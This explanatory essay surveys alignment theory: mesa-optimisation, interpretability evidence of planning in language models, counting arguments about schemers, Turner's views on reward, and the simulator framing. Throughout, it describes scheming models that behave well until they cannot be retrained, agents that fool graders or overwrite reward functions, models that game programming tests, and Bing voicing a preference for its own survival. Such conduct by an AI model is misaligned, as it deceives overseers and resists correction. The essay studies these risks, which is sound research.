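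They also expect training to favour compact solutions, and search is compact. Storing the route through a maze with 100,000 left-or-right turns takes 100,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might have 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. A network under enough pressure to be compact might therefore learn to search even if it only ever saw one maze. But this pressure favours general procedures, and not all of those are searches. For example, keeping your left hand on the wall gets you out of many mazes without comparing any routes.

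Hubinger and colleagues list several conditions that make mesa-optimisers less likely. Narrow tasks don't need them. Penalties on running time favour rules worked out in advance, and small networks may have no room for a search procedure. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search procedure if half of one is no better than none. A network without memory can't save the intermediate results of a search. If engineers supply the search themselves, as in a chess program, there is less benefit in the network learning its own.

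These considerations conflict when applied to a language model. The model is large and its task is broad, but it has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Its attention mechanism does give it a kind of memory, by letting it reuse what it computed at earlier tokens. Hubinger and colleagues offered all this as hypotheses, without experiments.

Of their conditions, the presence of humans is the most relevant to text. A network that predicts people has to represent how they make choices, and it might reuse that machinery to make choices itself. They suggest that predicting human behaviour could even require something like human judgement, including motives. A network that predicts a chess player's next move might recognise patterns, or it might search for moves that help the player win. Even if it searches, the aim of winning belongs to its model of that player. The same network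 needs a different aim to predict a game between beginners who just want to finish quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another argument that prediction leads to internal search. They say that to predict a complicated world, a network needs parts that steer its attention towards whatever matters most for the prediction. That seems likely in some form, but steering attention doesn't require a goal. For example, a network can learn to look back at the last word of the previous line whenever it reaches the end of a line of verse. Training selected this fixed rule, much as a designer selected the bottle cap's shape. A network that compared several uses of its limited computation and chose the most informative one would come closer to goal-directed search. Even then, it would aim to find useful information and have no preference about what happens outside the network.

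### Planning inside language models

Researchers can now look for this machinery directly, at least in simple cases. Training a model to predict the next word can reward it for looking one word further ahead. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher who worked on Anthropic's Claude gives the example of the answer "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", a model has to work out roughly what the following word is. Suppose "a" is right in 80% of such sentences. Working out the noun can then reduce the model's expected loss on the article from at least 0.50 to nearly zero.

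Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this on five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans should write "an" because it already represents the later word "accountant".

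The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen then looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and found some for the planned word that were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where a model had been right, and multiplying their activity by five made it much more likely where a model had been wrong.

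The best-known case of planning further ahead comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Haiku's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. To study how Haiku produced this line, they built a more readable approximation of the network from 30 million features. At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

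They then changed these features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed to suit. The same change at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues present these as examples, not a survey. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

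Other models handle rhyme differently. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma also rhymed, but the features for its rhyming word affected the output only just before it wrote that word. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in their larger Qwen models about 40% of the time by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words those models then wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

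In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how easily researchers could mistake stored information for a plan. They trained simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The classifiers worked better on larger models in all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, almost none did. Those models kept using the rhyming word in the first line as they wrote, rather than the information about the rhyme stored at the line break.

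Most of these models had training beyond prediction, so they don't show what prediction does alone, but a few results bear on that question. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma on programming problems. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, a feature for a later "1" was active while the fine-tuned model was predicting a comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1". The base model also planned on some of these problems, but less effectively, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning refined an ability that pretraining had created. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen's base models were slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on next-token prediction and measured how strongly their computation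 before the first output was related to later tokens. On text generated from a grammar, it was related mostly to the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems it was also related to distant ones. That measure is statistical, so it has the same weakness as the classifiers.

Pretraining may even weaken the pressure to plan. Every token in the context comes from a human document, so a model that fails to predict "an" still has "an" in its context when it predicts the next word. The mistake adds to the loss only once. In RL the model has to continue from its own "a", which may spoil the rest of the answer. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that RL on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan.

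These results give limited support to the claim that a predictor must run a goal-directed search. Haiku's behaviour meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour in a small way. When the researchers blocked one rhyme, it used another and changed the preceding words to fit. It also had two candidates active at once, which hints at search, although nobody has shown it scoring them against a criterion. But Gemma-2-2B produced an acceptable rhyme without any of this, so search isn't necessary for the task. The outcome in each experiment was also a word only a few tokens ahead in the model's own text, so none of the experiments tested for goals about the outside world.

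A language model's representation of someone else's plan could become its own plan. A poet who wrote "starving" may already have had "rabbit" in mind as the rhyme, so representing the intended rhyme helps the model predict the words leading up to it. During pretraining, that representation is only a guess about a finished document. When the model writes the poem itself, the same representation determines which words come next.

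### From internal search to goals about the world

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a network trained to be very good at prediction is unlikely to care only about prediction, and would end up with "all sorts of weird and alien pursuits". They also say that the best way to predict something is often to steer the world, as a scientist does by designing an experiment. But a network gains nothing by influencing events during pretraining on fixed text, so steering the world to predict it better would have to come from some other kind of training or selection.

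That leaves the pursuits unexplained. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neither lay out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. The criticism seems fair for pure prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question as moot because developers now also train models with RL to complete tasks. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, later took seriously the idea that language models are predictive models of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) looks for ways to use them safely by giving them the right context, but warns that some of the problems could be fatal.

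A system that searches internally need not have a goal about the world. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that a harder search would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is persuasive if the classifier scores superficial features of a plan, but less so if the search predicts each plan's consequences and scores those, because blackmail might then score well.

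### Counting possible goals

A more general argument, meant to fill the gap, is that many different goals would produce good behaviour in training and almost all of them are unintended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

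*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies this to *schemers*, AI systems that do well in training to gain power later. A system with almost any goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, has a reason to behave well until nobody can retrain it. Far fewer goals would make a system behave well as an end in itself. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a model that already has coherent goals, understands its own training and has had RL as well as pretraining. His estimate therefore assumes most of what the argument from prediction is meant to establish.

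Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers, out of 100 million such problems with 19,999 possible answers. The average function that fits the training problems gets only about 5,000 of the rest right, no better than guessing. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Bad solutions do exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5% of the time.

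Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely, because the number of possibilities depends on how you divide them up. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger and others answered in the comments that we should count settings of the weights, not functions. In a network with 20 on-off weights, a simple function that needs only five of them leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it, while only one setting produces a complicated function that needs all 20. Counted this way, simple functions are far more common, and the count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

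Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that this count can still favour unintended goals. "Pursue whatever goal these 15 weights happen to specify" is also a simple design, and nearly all of its 32,768 settings specify a goal nobody wanted. His argument works only if networks store their goals separately from their skills. Belrose and Pope think they don't, because a network trained for particular tasks doesn't need machinery that could serve any goal.

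Byrnes also pointed out that the comparison with addition is imperfect. Testing a network on new problems can show that it has only memorised its training problems, but a schemer would pass those tests too, so good results wouldn't be evidence against scheming. He granted that this matters only for systems capable of scheming, and doubted that scheming is a good description of today's language models.

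Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals adds once we weight them by how likely they are. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. I don't think the number of possible goals alone answers this question.

 

Carlsmith also concedes that arguments from the number of goals can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training selects among them. He is most convinced by a looser version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would prevent it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once said the same about memorisation. Their parody shows that the number of unintended goals is not enough to make one likely. It doesn't show that training selects the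 intended goal, because success at addition is little evidence of how training selects between goals that produce the same behaviour.

Bengio's argument that dangerous predictors are rare is also a kind of counting argument. It reaches the opposite conclusion from Carlsmith's because Bengio counts the answers predictors give, while Carlsmith counts goals. Both arguments need an explanation of how training changes the proportions.

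### The missing argument

Demski thinks much of this debate addresses the wrong question. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he describes talking to someone who thought mesa-optimisers might arise in systems trained to pursue rewards, but not in networks trained only to predict, such as GPT. He answers that the arguments for expecting mesa-optimisers were only illustrations, so refuting them doesn't show that a system is safe. For him, the core problem is that nobody has an argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimisers.

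Training that favours simple networks should favour a plain predictor over a mesa-optimiser, because a plain predictor needs only a model of the world, while a mesa-optimiser also needs a goal and a way to plan. Demski objects that a model of a world full of people already contains goals and planning, which a mesa-optimiser could reuse with little added complexity. A short piece of added code might be enough to turn a harmless predictor into a harmful one.

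Favouring fast networks doesn't clearly help either. A strict enough limit on computation would exclude long searches, but human brains also produce each word with limited processing, so a limit loose enough for human-level ability would also allow human-like planning. A system that runs for months could also spread a long calculation over many small steps.

Demski describes one method that does give a guarantee. Developers take, say, 100 candidate predictors and release an answer only when all of them agree. If at least one is both accurate and harmless, the harmful ones can stop an answer from being released but can't change it. But if all 100 came from the same kind of training and shared the same unintended goal, they could agree on a harmful answer.

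## The view that a loss shapes a network without giving it a goal

Carlsmith and Demski ask whether training will give a network the intended goal or some other one. Alex Turner thinks researchers often make a mistake before they reach that question, by treating a loss as the description of a goal that a network might adopt. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it is used to make. Turner argues that developers should likewise choose a loss for its effect on the network.

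### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner distinguishes four things that people mean by the word:

- The *physical loss* is the computation that runs on a machine during training and leads to changes in the weights.
- The *mathematical loss* is a function, such as cross-entropy, about which people can prove theorems.
- A loss can supposedly *represent a goal*, as when someone asks for a loss that is "aligned" with writing good novels.
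- An agent can *care about* its loss and try to keep it low.

He would keep the first two meanings, drop the third, and ask anyone who uses the fourth to say exactly what the agent cares about.

Suppose a developer says that a loss is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. Turner lists several things this could mean. It could mean that a system can get a low physical loss only if it has written a good novel. It could mean that, in an idealised version of the problem, the mathematical loss is lowest for text that belongs in good novels. Or it could mean that training a particular network on this loss produces a model that readily writes good novels when asked.

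One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 admired novels is lowest for a model that matches their text, so the second claim is roughly true. But a network that had memorised all 1,000 would have a loss close to zero and might be unable to write a new one. Whether the third claim is true depends on the loss, the network, its starting weights and the rest of its training. Turner would prefer the developer to describe how the model should think and behave, and then explain why training on this loss would produce such a model.

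Readers of Turner's argument tried to design a better loss for novels. One suggested having several people rate each novel the model wrote, and training a second network to predict their ratings. Another doubted that ratings would work, because readers can take years to realise that a novel has changed them. Even with perfect ratings, the developer would know only which novels to reward, not what the model had learned by writing them.

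The fourth meaning is ambiguous too. An agent that wants a low loss might want a particular number in the computer's memory to be low, or it might want its predictions to match what happens. The first agent would overwrite the number with zero if it could, while the second would have no reason to.

### What a reward does to a network

Turner applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning in 2022 and summed it up as "reward is not the optimization target". He was discussing policy-gradient methods, where the reward multiplies an update that makes the network's latest output more likely.

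His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In a simple invented model, the probability that the robot picks up what is in front of it is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}},$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the robot detects rubbish, and $x_2$ is 1 if the robot represents the fact that picking it up will earn a reward. Both weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, start at 0, so the robot picks up rubbish half the time. If it has no concept of reward, $x_2$ is always 0. After one rewarded success, with a learning rate of 1, $w_1$ rises to 0.5 and $w_2$ stays at 0, because $w_2$ had no effect on what the robot did. The robot now picks up rubbish 62% of the time, and it still has no concept of reward.

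The update rule also doesn't depend on what the reward is supposed to measure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes RL with random rewards, where training follows the usual procedure but the reward doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. Each reward still makes the answer that earned it more likely. With the basic rule, these updates cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 and random rewards favour none of them. Rewards therefore change a network systematically only if some outputs earn more reward on average than others.

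Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. A robot of this kind would press its own reward button instead of picking up the rubbish. Turner argues that RL doesn't produce such agents by default, though he doesn't claim that it never could. He thinks people who assume that it does so by default need to explain how.

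Some RL theorems prove that an algorithm will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as the agent trying every action in every situation. An agent that met those conditions, in a world where cocaine was extremely rewarding, would eventually cross the planet to get some. Real agents can't explore like that, because many actions would destroy them.

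A more common argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze where every door is red, an agent can get the same score whether it wants to reach doors, to reach red things or to get reward. This is a good answer to the argument, but it doesn't rule out that an agent will want reward.

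Turner also thinks a robot that already wants tidy rooms would choose not to press its button. It could predict that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing until the robot stopped caring about rubbish, leaving the rooms untidy. This argument applies only to a robot that has a settled goal and understands its own training quite well.

Turner's evidence from people is mixed. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising activity in his brain's reward circuits. But Turner also cites a 1986 medical report of a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, neglecting her family and her health. Turner uses the case to argue that nobody should want an agent to maximise such a signal. The case also shows that someone with other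 values can come to pursue the signal once the button is within reach. He advises keeping the equivalent button away from AI systems until they can predict what pressing it would do.

### Prediction as a job

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He thinks the common dismissal of language models as "just" next-token predictors confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does inside.

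He compares language models with people at several levels. Evolution shaped the human brain by favouring survival and reproduction, and AI companies play a similar role for language models. Both produced something that learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, much as a language model learns by predicting tokens. The next level down is the knowledge and methods that this learning creates. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but then does sums by carrying the one, without thinking about the teacher's next word or about reproduction.

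The lowest level is the machinery that carries out these methods, and it can look very strange. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires counting the characters already in the line. Using a separate feature for each possible count would take 100 features for lines of up to 100 characters, while a single feature that grows with the count couldn't distinguish such fine gradations. Claude instead uses a method that nobody designed or could have guessed from the loss. It represents the count as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating one curve relative to another.

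Alexander's argument is a convincing reply to people who infer from the training task that a model can't reason. It doesn't depend much on predictive coding, since the comparison with evolution is enough. But it does little to show whether a model has goals. A network could count characters on a helix without having any goals, or it could use equally strange mechanisms to pursue a goal.

Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, gives an example that is more directly about goals. A user can ask GPT-3, an early language model, to choose difficult text for its own future training. If it agrees, it is choosing text that it will predict badly, so it doesn't seem to want low prediction error. This rules out a desire for low error on the next batch of text, but a system that wanted low error in the long run might make the same choice, because difficult text is often the most useful to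 learn from.

### Why Turner rejects the inner and outer problems

In criticising the division between outer and inner alignment, Turner objects mainly to a three-step plan. Developers find an objective that captures what they want so well that a very capable system could safely maximise it, train the system on that objective, and then make sure that it cares only about the objective. He thinks the first and last steps are both extremely hard and unnecessary.

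Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds, so they score each of its plans by how many diamonds a very clever person would expect the plan to produce. A system that cares only about the score, and not about diamonds, will look for plans that the person overrates, and a capable system considering a vast number of plans will probably find some. Turner is 95% confident that any such scoring method can be fooled in ways unrelated to what it was meant to measure. Developers would then be building one part of a system to fool another part, while trying to make the second part impossible to fool. He would rather they trained the system to care about diamonds directly.

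Penalties don't solve the problem for a system whose only goal is a high score. A physical machine has to compute any score, and the system could interfere with that machine. If interfering loses the system 1,000 points but adds one point at each of the next million steps, it still gains 999,000 points overall.

Turner also argues that a loss doesn't have to describe the desired result to be useful. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, and stop rewarding this once the dog can do more. Similarly, a reward could be useful for a short period of training even if maximising it forever would be disastrous.

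A system can also have more than one goal. People care about their families, food, music and much else, and can often serve several of these at once, as when a shopper who wants apples and bananas buys both in one trip. Turner thinks an AI system that cared about both people and paperclips might protect people while making paperclips. He acknowledges that a weak value might not last. Someone who fears spiders but finds them interesting may go to therapy to lose the fear, and an AI system might similarly remove its own weak concern for people.

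Turner also argues that human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuits, since people learn to care about things other than those circuits' output. On his account, developers who try to eliminate inner alignment failures are ruling out the only process known to have produced human values. He counts this as about one bit of evidence against the inner–outer approach, enough to double the odds against it. Even one bit may be too much, because the values people ended up with would have counted as human values whatever process produced them. The human case shows that a mind can acquire decent values without a perfect reward, but it doesn't show that a network trained in a different way would acquire similar ones.

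### What the division is still useful for

Evan Hubinger, who helped invent the division, agrees with Turner on more than the essay's title suggests. He has said that the terms imply developers should find an aligned loss and then build a model that optimises it, and has called this "our biggest mistake".

Hubinger also gave Turner a looser definition, which Turner finds much easier to accept. Suppose a trainer watches an AI system through one-way glass and rewards it each time it appears to reach a gold coin at the end of a maze. On this definition, training succeeds if the system ends up caring about gold coins. The system could trick the trainer with a fake video, but a system that wants gold coins would have no reason to do so, because the trick wouldn't get it any. Turner summarised Hubinger's reply as saying that developers should still worry about such tricks in practice, and Hubinger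 agreed with the summary. Developers would need more rewards to rule out a system that also wants silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training.

The division also helps developers locate a failure. Fixing the cleaning robot that breaks its camera requires a different reward, while fixing the agent in the maze with red doors requires different mazes. One of Turner's readers defended the two terms for this reason. Turner accepted the distinction, so the remaining disagreement was largely about vocabulary. Turner preferred plainer descriptions, such as "bad action rewarded" for the first kind of failure.

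Another reader made the stronger objection that training tends to correct bad behaviour that would receive a high loss, so it is useful to ask which behaviours those are. The reader added that people predict language models' behaviour fairly well by asking what the best prediction would be, given what a model seems to know. In the reader's view, anyone who wants to replace this method with an account of how training shapes a network's thinking should show that it predicts behaviour better.

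A third reader agreed that a loss shapes a network without determining its goals, but thought this made alignment harder. Developers can write down a loss precisely, so they would have more control over a network that adopted its loss than over one whose goals depend on a long series of updates that nobody understands. Alignment still looks difficult to Turner. His argument removes the need for a perfect loss, but it doesn't provide a method for getting good goals from an imperfect one.

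Experience with current models gives some support to Turner's view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. Their developers did this without finding a loss that is safe to optimise without limit. But, as the title suggests, success with these models does not show that the same methods will work on much more capable ones.

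### Gwern's objection

The independent researcher Gwern argues that Turner's conclusion about reward fails even for the policy-gradient methods he was discussing. Gwern imagines a game with two buttons, where pressing the left one gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right one gives 0. A simple network that receives no input learns to press the left button. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pressing left, because it has only learned a habit.

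A network with memory can be trained by the same method through many swaps, with a record of its past rewards as input. Its weights stay fixed after training. When the rewards are swapped again, the network presses the wrong button perhaps five times, receives nothing, and switches. It has learned a procedure for finding whichever button gives a reward.

A few misses are enough to justify switching buttons. Suppose the good button now pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. Each miss on the button that was good multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three misses the odds are 64 to 99, so staying is still better, but a fourth miss raises them to 256 to 99, which makes switching better. Training for reward can favour a network that does something equivalent to this calculation, even though the training algorithm has no representation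 of buttons or payouts.

The example shows that the type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether the trained network uses information about reward to choose its actions. Gwern makes the same point with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can plan to win at Go. It is less clear that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Succeeding in this game means getting payouts, so the game can't show what the network would do if it had to choose between reward and completing the task.

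Turner accepts that some systems do optimise reward. A program that generates 20 answers, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one searches for reward every time it runs. He and his critics disagree about systems such as AlphaZero, which combine search with a network's learned estimates of who will win. They also disagree about how much the original argument applies to language models, which learn to make plans and may learn what their graders reward.

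### The 2025 update

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December 2025 he replied that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to do well, such as writing the expected answers to a test into its program. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner said almost all the observed cases were specification gaming, which his 2022 argument wasn't about.

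Turner had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's research on reward hacking, in a comment posted under the name TurnTrout. OpenAI had compared its models to people who exploit loopholes to get money. Turner objected that those people already want money, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward and is only changed by it. He agreed that such a model might be trying to pass the tests.

He stands by two of his claims from 2022, that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. The third claim, that RL won't produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal, is a prediction, and he has become less confident in it. He cites as evidence for it an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

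Turner withdrew one of his arguments for the prediction. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in RL, before it had learned what reward was. That is plausible for a robot that starts with random weights, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, RL and cheating before RL begins. In the invented model of the rubbish robot, similar pretraining means that $x_2$ can be 1 from the start. One rewarded success then raises both weights to 0.5, and the expectation of reward affects the robot's next decision as much as the sight of rubbish does.

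He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains many stories in which clever AI systems try to get reward, and a model that identifies with those systems may act like them. Language models have also been easier to steer than he expected, so developers could probably make one prioritise reward if they tried.

It is hard to tell whether a model has done so. If it writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It might want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner therefore published a test that would count against his prediction. Researchers would have to report a system trained with RL that meets three conditions:

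1. When it must choose between a higher reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without a higher signal, it chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard RL, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

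A second, stricter test is whether RL alone caused the behaviour. Researchers could meet it by repeating the result with a model that had never read about AI, by showing that the behaviour remains after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or by tracing the behaviour convincingly to RL. Turner predicts that no one will meet either test.

Both tests leave out much worrying behaviour. A model that found the hidden answers to every programming task, but never interfered with its reward, wouldn't meet the third condition. Some readers therefore asked why the distinction matters. One answer is that it changes what developers should do. If a system wants reward, they should focus on securing the grader, because the system's behaviour will depend on what it expects the grader to score. If it has learned to want something that only accompanied reward in training, developers won't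 find out what that is by securing the grader.

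## The view that a predictor portrays characters who have goals

Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely, partly because a language model may act like the AI systems in stories it was trained on. Some researchers go further and explain most of a language model's apparent goals this way. They think a text predictor has no goal about the world but can continue a text as someone with a goal would, just as a novelist can write a murderer's speech without wanting anyone dead.

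The pseudonymous writer janus developed the idea in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A *simulator* is a predictive model that runs in a loop, adding each token it generates to the context for the next. A *simulated character* (janus's word is "simulacrum") is a person or other agent that appears in the resulting text. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match without favouring either. A language model can likewise write both sides of an argument, or give a villain a clever plan and then make it fail because villains' plans usually fail in stories.

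Janus also rejects the idea that a simulator is an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent might write repetitive text to make the next token easier to predict, or resist being switched off. Pretraining on fixed text does not reward either behaviour.

### How a prompt narrows the range of authors

Suppose a prompt consists of one sentence: "The council votes on the bypass on Tuesday." A model could continue it as either of two authors:

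- A campaigner might write, "Come to the town hall at seven and help us save the meadow."
- A haulage firm might write, "Please email your councillor tonight and ask for a yes."

The two continuations are attempts to influence the vote in opposite directions, and the same weights can produce both. A local reporter whose only aim was to inform readers might also have written the first sentence.

If $c$ is the text so far and $a$ is a kind of author, an ideal predictor gives the next words $x$ the probability

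$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\,p(x\mid a,c).$$

Once those words are in the text, the probability of each kind of author changes by Bayes' rule:

$$p(a\mid c,x)=\frac{p(a\mid c)\,p(x\mid a,c)}{p(x\mid c)}.$$

Suppose the next words are "The meadow", which the reporter would write 2% of the time, the campaigner 10% and the firm 1%. The words after that are "cannot speak for itself", which the reporter would write 0.1% of the time, the campaigner 2% and the firm 0.1%.

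| Kind of author | After the first sentence | After "The meadow" | After "cannot speak for itself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 50% | 24% | 2% |
| Campaigner | 30% | 71% | 98% |
| Haulage firm | 20% | 5% | under 1% |

The text now reads as though its writer wants to stop the bypass. The model does the same calculation whether a user typed these words or the model generated them. If the model picks "The meadow" by chance, it will probably go on writing as a campaigner.

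A real network need not contain a list of authors. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take no position on how a network represents its characters, and offer the idea as a way to describe behaviour. They illustrate it with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each answer rules out some objects. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. (A chatbot that can write private notes could record an object at the start and keep to it.)

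Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works like the object in this game. The developer's opening instructions describe the character briefly, and the conversation fills in the rest, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. People in the training text usually want to survive, and many AI systems in science fiction attack humans to protect themselves, so a model can produce such a sentence without wanting to survive.

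This explanation gives limited reassurance, because a chatbot that can send email or move money can do as much damage by acting on a portrayed goal as on a real one. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricked someone into sending money, learning that it was only playing a role would be little comfort to the victim.

### Asking a predictor for useful text

If a prompt selects which author a predictor portrays, developers might get safe and useful work by describing a safe and useful author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this strategy. A developer could, for example, give the model the opening of a research paper by careful human scientists and have it write the rest.

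The main danger they identify is that the model may predict the work of another AI system without the developer knowing. Suppose the prompt describes a brilliant paper from 2060. The predictor estimates that people write 90% of papers that year and AI systems with harmful aims write 10%. If one in 1,000 of the human papers and one in ten of the AI papers are brilliant enough to fit the prompt, the probability that an AI system wrote this one is

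$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.001}\approx 0.92.$$

An accurate predictor would then mostly write what a harmful AI system would write, including any traps, although the predictor has no harmful aim of its own. If the prompt describes an ordinary paper that both kinds of author are equally likely to write, the probability stays at 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The more ability a developer asks for, the less likely it is that the author is human.

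Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest carefully conditioning a language model to predict what human authors would write. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such a model, but they don't claim it would be safe at any level of ability. They also worry about predictions that come true because people act on them. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem of authorship by estimating what is true rather than continuing text in any author's voice.

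### Goal-agnostic predictors

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a competition on building AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, argues that the simulator's lack of goals is worth protecting. It calls such a predictor *goal agnostic*, meaning that the predictor maps each input to an output and cannot accurately be described as preferring some state of the world regardless of the input. Depending on the prompt, it may produce a smuggler's plans or a customs officer's plans to catch him. People are not goal agnostic, even though their upbringing shaped what they want, because they have preferences before anyone asks them a question.

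The argument rests on calibration, which means that events the model gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. To steer events, a predictor would have to give some token a higher or lower probability than the evidence justifies, which a predictor with no systematic errors would not do. The essay explicitly assumes away one exception, where several self-fulfilling forecasts would be equally accurate and the predictor could choose between them.

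According to the essay, three features of common training methods could destroy this property:

- Fine-tuning can damage calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on a broad exam became less accurate after fine-tuning. The essay calls this an unwanted side effect, and doesn't treat it as proof that the model had acquired a goal.
- A single reward can combine several qualities. If a grader adds a score for niceness to a score for correctness, a model can earn the same total by being very nice and often wrong. Accurate probabilities may earn nothing, so training can sacrifice them.
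- A grader may give a reward only at the end of a long task. Many different sequences of steps can then earn the reward, and training directly favours planning across them.

The essay instead proposes labelling training text separately for each quality and letting users request the levels they want. Its example is a very nice but almost entirely wrong reply, which cheerfully explains that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers but never built a civilisation because they can't swim. A model has to represent niceness and correctness as different things to write this reply.

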